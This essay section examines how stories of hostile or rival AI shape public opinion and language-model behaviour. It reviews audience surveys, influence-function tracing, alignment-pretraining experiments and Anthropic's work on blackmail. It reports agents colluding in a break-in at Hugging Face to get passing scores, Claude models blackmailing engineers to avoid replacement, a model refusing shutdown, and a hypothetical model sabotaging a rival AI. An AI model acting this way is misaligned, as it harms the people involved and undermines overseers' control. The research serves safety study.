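METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of a single internal OpenAI model. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Their cooperation is weak evidence of how two AIs with different goals would behave, because these agents lacked the clash of goals that step 3 of the builder argument requires. They all wanted passing scores, and one agent's pass apparently did not make passing harder for the others.

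Copies also find it easier to trust one another. An agent can guess how its copy will react by considering how it would react itself, but an AI from another company might have been trained very differently. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that looked far too brief to make sense, and suggests this was because they were the same or similar models doing similar work. Two unrelated AIs would have to build that understanding first, and each might worry that the other was using the time to prepare an attack.

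Copies of the same model don't always cooperate, though. In Payne's match between two copies of Claude, one threatened a strategic nuclear strike by the sixth turn. It may not have known that its opponent was a copy, but the game gave the two sides opposing interests, and their identical weights didn't prevent the threat. This suggests that the agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated largely because they had a common problem.

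The incident is better evidence about scenarios in which copies work together. The video version of Sable depends on the loyalty of its copies, and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents makes that loyalty more believable. Their behaviour also weakens Kraus's hope that large numbers of AI agents would resist a takeover by one of them. If most agents are copies of a few models, they may share the same faults, and hundreds could join a takeover before many object.

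No AI in these tests and incidents attacked another AI because it might become a rival. The replacement tests come closest, but a model defending its assigned work might respond to any interruption in the same way. A real case would need evidence that the AI acted without instructions and because the other AI was a competitor. If the other AI was merely in the way of a task, or had files the first was trying to get, the attack would be closer to the break-in at Hugging Face.

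Researchers could test directly whether an AI interferes with another because they are rivals. They could give two models from different companies goals that conflict over a scarce resource, such as computing time, and let the first interfere with the second at some risk to its own work. The prompts would not stress the goals or suggest interference. A second set of runs would be identical except that the second model had no use for the resource. If the first model interfered in 30 per cent of the runs with a competitor and 5 per cent of the runs without one, rivalry would be a reasonable explanation. If the figures were 30 and 28 per cent, the model would just be inclined to interfere, whether or not it had a competitor.

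## What such stories do to readers and to language models

Readers of these stories help decide which warnings governments take seriously, and AI companies train language models on text that includes the stories. Researchers have looked for effects on both readers and models, but mostly from depictions of hostile or dangerous AI in general rather than of machines that kill their rivals.

### What audiences take from films and debates

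The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether films were turning Americans against autonomous weapons, which can attack people without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of borrowing a fear from Hollywood. In the experiment, which they published in 2018 and summarised for the politics site Good Authority, Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The experiment also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's opinions.

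Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this opposition among the most devoted fans. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but their summary gives no figure for it. When people explained their fears in their own words, most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill, and few mentioned science fiction.

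People who already worry about machines may choose to watch more of these films, so the link between watching and opposition doesn't show that the films caused the opposition. The reminder is better evidence because Young and Carpenter assigned it at random, but it affected only a small group. If a tenth of the sample were devoted fans, about 50 of them would have received the reminder first. The experiment also couldn't detect an influence everyone shared. If decades of *Terminator* films had made all Americans slightly more nervous, both halves of the sample would have been affected equally.

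*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed a nationally representative sample of people in the UK about eight common narratives about AI, four optimistic and four pessimistic. Of those surveyed, 42 per cent could give a plausible definition of AI and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. Films may be one reason for the confusion, but the survey didn't vary what people had watched, and newspapers also often illustrate articles about AI with robots. Whatever its cause, the confusion matters because Earworm and Sable both start as software on somebody's servers, and a person looking out for robots would miss them.

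An event at Harvard University in March 2026 moved opinions much further. It was a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions, all about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that contains the Sable scenario. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who wanted the world to treat this risk as a priority rose only from 93 to 96 per cent, because almost everyone already agreed.

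People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most, with 60 per cent raising their estimate and nobody lowering it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 per cent lowered it. The experts had presumably heard the arguments before. But the respondents had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group that spent the evening on something else. The survey also can't separate the effect of the story from that of the arguments or of sitting in a room full of worried people.

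Giving people different texts at random would remove some of these problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts each read one of four passages. These were a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, a warning each from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and a news article that didn't mention extinction. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a "Doomsday" packet of articles about large-scale risks, partly to check whether one reading session can change views at all.

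Neither design isolates the effect of a plot, because the texts also differ in their authors and arguments. To isolate it, researchers would have to give one group an argument as an essay and another group the same argument as a story. A third group could read a version in which the AI is malicious instead of indifferent. The same comparison would show whether the Sable video persuades people through its reasoning or its drama.

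### Whether the fiction helps people understand the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their Sable story by saying that some people find the danger more real once they have pictured one path to it. A small exchange between readers of the computer scientist Cal Newport's blog supports them. One reader complained that people who warn about AI never explain how it would kill everyone, since it has no body to destroy crops or spread a disease. Another replied that it could shut down electricity, water and telecommunications, after which most people would starve within months, and recommended two books that describe such events. The first reader might still find this unlikely, but now has a specific sequence of events to question.

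Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who ran a London think tank on superintelligence, argues in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that popular films have confused the debate about it. He says that nearly all careful writers on the subject reject the idea of a robot uprising and instead fear an AI that is indifferent to people. Critics still attack the plots of films, and some attribute those plots to writers who have rejected them. The plots are easy to attack. In *The Matrix*, for example, machines farm human bodies for electricity, although a body generates about as much as a potato and needs far more upkeep. Eden makes an exception for *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina*, whose AIs he finds subtler and more rational.

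Eden's contrast between malice and indifference leaves out the builder argument. A machine that follows this argument needn't hate people, but it can't be indifferent to them, because it has to pay close attention to what they might build. Eden's main example of malice is Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, which sends robots to hunt people down. But Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) point out in *SciFi-Benchmark* that Skynet launches its nuclear strike because it sees humans as a threat to its existence. Omohundro's chess robot has the same reason for killing its roboticist. Skynet's motive is therefore fairly close to what safety researchers worry about. The gunfights and metal skeletons are misleading, and audiences may remember the robots but forget why Skynet attacked.

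The films also show a visible struggle, whereas many safety researchers fear a quick defeat, so audiences may feel safe as long as no war has started. This effect is plausible, but none of the surveys above measured whether audiences expect a fair fight or learned to expect one from films. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* also covers the limitations of non-fictional narratives, so better films alone might not correct that expectation.

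Newport thinks superintelligence itself belongs in fiction. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Several Anthropic employees also wrote online that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people. Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He calls the idea that AI systems will improve themselves a 1960s trope that lets people discuss science fiction solemnly without engaging with the technical details.

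Newport also thinks these ideas affect the people who build AI. Someone who believes that humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way, and he blames this attitude for the break-in at Hugging Face. He compares OpenAI's experiment to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one will go long enough without crashing to win a contest. He concedes that OpenAI may also have wanted a good result before selling shares to the public, and his evidence about motives comes from talking to people connected with the companies. Still, a survey of 1,000 ordinary Americans would miss this kind of influence, because it works through a few hundred unusually powerful people.

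An idea's appearance in fiction is poor evidence of whether it will become real, so calling superintelligence a fairy tale doesn't refute the arguments about it. Jules Verne wrote about a voyage to the Moon a century before anyone went there, and H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine, which nobody has built. Newport's claim that no known method leads to superintelligence is a better objection because it doesn't depend on whether the idea has appeared in stories.

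One reader answered that claim by citing ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The reader said that the best models scored no higher than 2 per cent on it early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Another reader objected that such tests measure knowledge, not raw intelligence. If the first reader is right about the scores, such fast progress makes it harder to be confident that superintelligence is many inventions away, but doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

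A safety researcher commenting on Newport's earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, agreed with him that language models won't lead to superintelligence and that it won't arrive within five years. But the researcher "strenuously" disagreed that this was a reason to stop discussing it, and wanted Newport to say plainly if he thinks superintelligence is impossible, like time travel.

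### Tracing an answer back to a story

Unlike human readers, language models are exposed to these stories through training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. In post-training, its developers train it further to be a useful and well-behaved assistant. If an assistant objects to being switched off, people may reasonably wonder whether it learned this from a novel.

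Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for the passages behind particular answers. An influence function estimates how much more or less likely a model would be to give an answer if its training text had included a passage one more time. Retraining the model for every passage would take far too long, so the method works from the finished model:

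influence = −(slope of f) × H⁻¹ × (slope of L).

Here f measures how likely the answer is, and L is the model's error in predicting the passage. The slope of each is how fast it changes as the model's weights change. H measures how strongly the rest of the training text resists a change in the weights. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, the slope of f is 3, the slope of L is −2 and H is 4. Another copy of the passage would raise the weight by 2/4 = 0.5 for each unit of extra emphasis, which would raise the answer's score by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the slope of L were 0.1 instead, the extra copy would make the answer slightly less likely. In a large model, H is a table with billions of rows and columns, so Grosse and colleagues had to approximate it. They applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights.

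In one of the answers, an assistant asked to consent to being shut down refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential passage the search found was a scene with the computer HAL from Arthur C. Clarke's sequel to *2001*. The crew are about to leave HAL's ship, one of them suspects that HAL is lonely, and HAL says it is sorry they can't stay. Another highly ranked passage followed a man close to death in a desert, and a third described a day of chronic illness as an argument between parts of the body.

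For a much smaller model, with 810 million weights, the most influential passages had nothing in common with the answer except words such as "continue" and "existing". One was about bishops in colonial America and another about coalition politics in Israel. The larger model seems to have connected the request with the general idea of wanting to go on living, and two of its three passages had no AI in them. A model could therefore learn to plead for its life from plenty of other text even if every story about computers were removed from its training. HAL isn't murderous in this scene, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model would learn to attack a rival.

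Grosse and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They searched only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed more influential passages. The refusal came from an assistant that had been trained further, but they ran their calculations on the model from before that training. Their method estimates the effect of a small change near the finished model, so it may miss larger changes during training. Influence was also spread over many passages, so HAL's farewell was only one of the sources of the refusal.

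### Changing how AI appears in the training text

A more direct test is to train several models on different text and compare them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion weights each. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most documents about AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL, about 9 per cent of the text in all. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus many invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's invented documents the AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. These documents included science fiction passages and film summaries, as well as imitation news articles, lectures and research papers.

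Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. An AI model had written the scenarios from real texts about AI safety. In one, based on the passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor, the model chooses between building a successor that accepts its developers' goals and one that is secretly loyal to the model itself.

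The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| What the model read about AI | Questions similar to the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
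| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The text that models read about AI clearly affected their choices. But a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance. Adding bad examples made no difference to the second set of questions, perhaps because the ordinary text already contained plenty of bad examples. The good examples had much larger effects, which carried over to situations the examples hadn't covered.

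The differences partly survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later, but they found that some other ways of adding the bad examples did lasting harm.

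These experiments can't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter also removed news and safety research, including the papers in which researchers warn about such behaviour. The models were small by current standards, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than carrying out a plan.

### Anthropic's account of its own models

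Anthropic has blamed similar text for misbehaviour in models that people used. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the company's Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in tests where the models faced replacement. They concluded that post-training had mostly failed to prevent such behaviour, rather than accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the tests let the models act using tools. The researchers think that, without relevant safety training, Claude treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. It had "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

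In one test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The difference fits the idea that the model was playing a character, and that safety training had mainly improved the character called Claude. Anthropic's public statement about the cause was firmer than the research. The company said the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ..." (Euronews, 2026). Internet text includes much more than fiction, and some of it is written by people trying to prevent the behaviour.

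To change Claude's expectations, the researchers trained models on new stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation and explained its reasons. Adding about 12,000 of them to other training documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A larger mixture of stories and documents about Claude's intended values cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

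Success with good stories doesn't prove that bad ones caused the problem, since training can reduce misbehaviour that stories didn't cause. Other kinds of training also worked. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on scenes very like the tests, in which an AI refused to misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, but rewriting the scenes so that the AI also discussed its values reduced it to 3 per cent.

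Some of those practice scenes involved a rival. In one, an AI that inspects damaged ships is competing with another system, NeptunAI, to handle all future repairs. NeptunAI has missed serious faults, and staff emails suggest sabotaging it, but the AI declines. The researchers kept only scenes with this outcome, so the scene can't be used to estimate how often a model would refuse. It does show that a developer can include rivalry in the training text and give it a different ending.

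Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the public version of the research, says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of trials. The company accepts that its tests can't rule out other dangerous behaviour.

There is also evidence that models don't simply copy fictional machines. Sermanet and colleagues had a language model recall decisions by AIs and robots in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and asked people which actions they would want in a sample of these dilemmas. The fictional machines' decisions matched people's preferences only 21.2 per cent of the time. A modern model's choices matched them 79.4 per cent of the time, though it had presumably been trained on many of the same plots. Under prompts designed to make it misbehave, the figure fell to 23.3 per cent. Some of the recalled plots were inaccurate,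 and choosing an answer is easier than acting under pressure. But the results suggest that a model can learn these stories without imitating the machines in them, unless a prompt pushes it to misbehave.

### Why imitation could be dangerous

The Next Web (2026) describes the blackmail as the simplest kind of failure, in which a model learned a pattern from stories and repeated it when a test looked similar. On this account, the model needs no goals of its own to make a threat, but the threat has the same effect on the engineer who receives it as it would if the model were trying to survive.

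The same could happen with a plot about rivals:

1. A company gives a model an important task and the tools to carry it out.
2. The model learns that another AI is about to take over the work.
3. The situation resembles stories in which a machine strikes first.
4. The model produces the next step of such a story, and its tools carry it out.

None of these steps requires the model to fear the other AI or to have worked out that it would gain from attacking. An attack could also be very unlikely in any one conversation and still happen often. Suppose a company's models handle 100 million tasks a day, one task in a million resembles the plot, and the model acts it out in 5 per cent of those cases. That would be five attacks a day.

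A machine that was imitating a story would probably be easier to stop than one that had reasoned its way to the builder argument. It might attack when it had nothing to gain, announce its plan like a film villain, or give up when the situation no longer resembled the story. But some fictional machines are patient and secretive. A model that imitated the AI in "Background gods" would hide its abilities from its makers, and a more capable model could hide them better.

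The remedies differ too, because new stories may weaken a habit that came from old ones but wouldn't remove a real advantage in disabling a competitor. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. A model rewarded for beating other AIs by any means could likewise learn to sabotage them without having read a story about it.

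In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing examples of AI behaving badly, so this evidence doesn't mean authors need to stop writing about dangerous machines. Many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it. "The Demiurge's Older Brother" has roughly this form, since its superintelligence considers the danger from possible rivals and decides to spare the weak.
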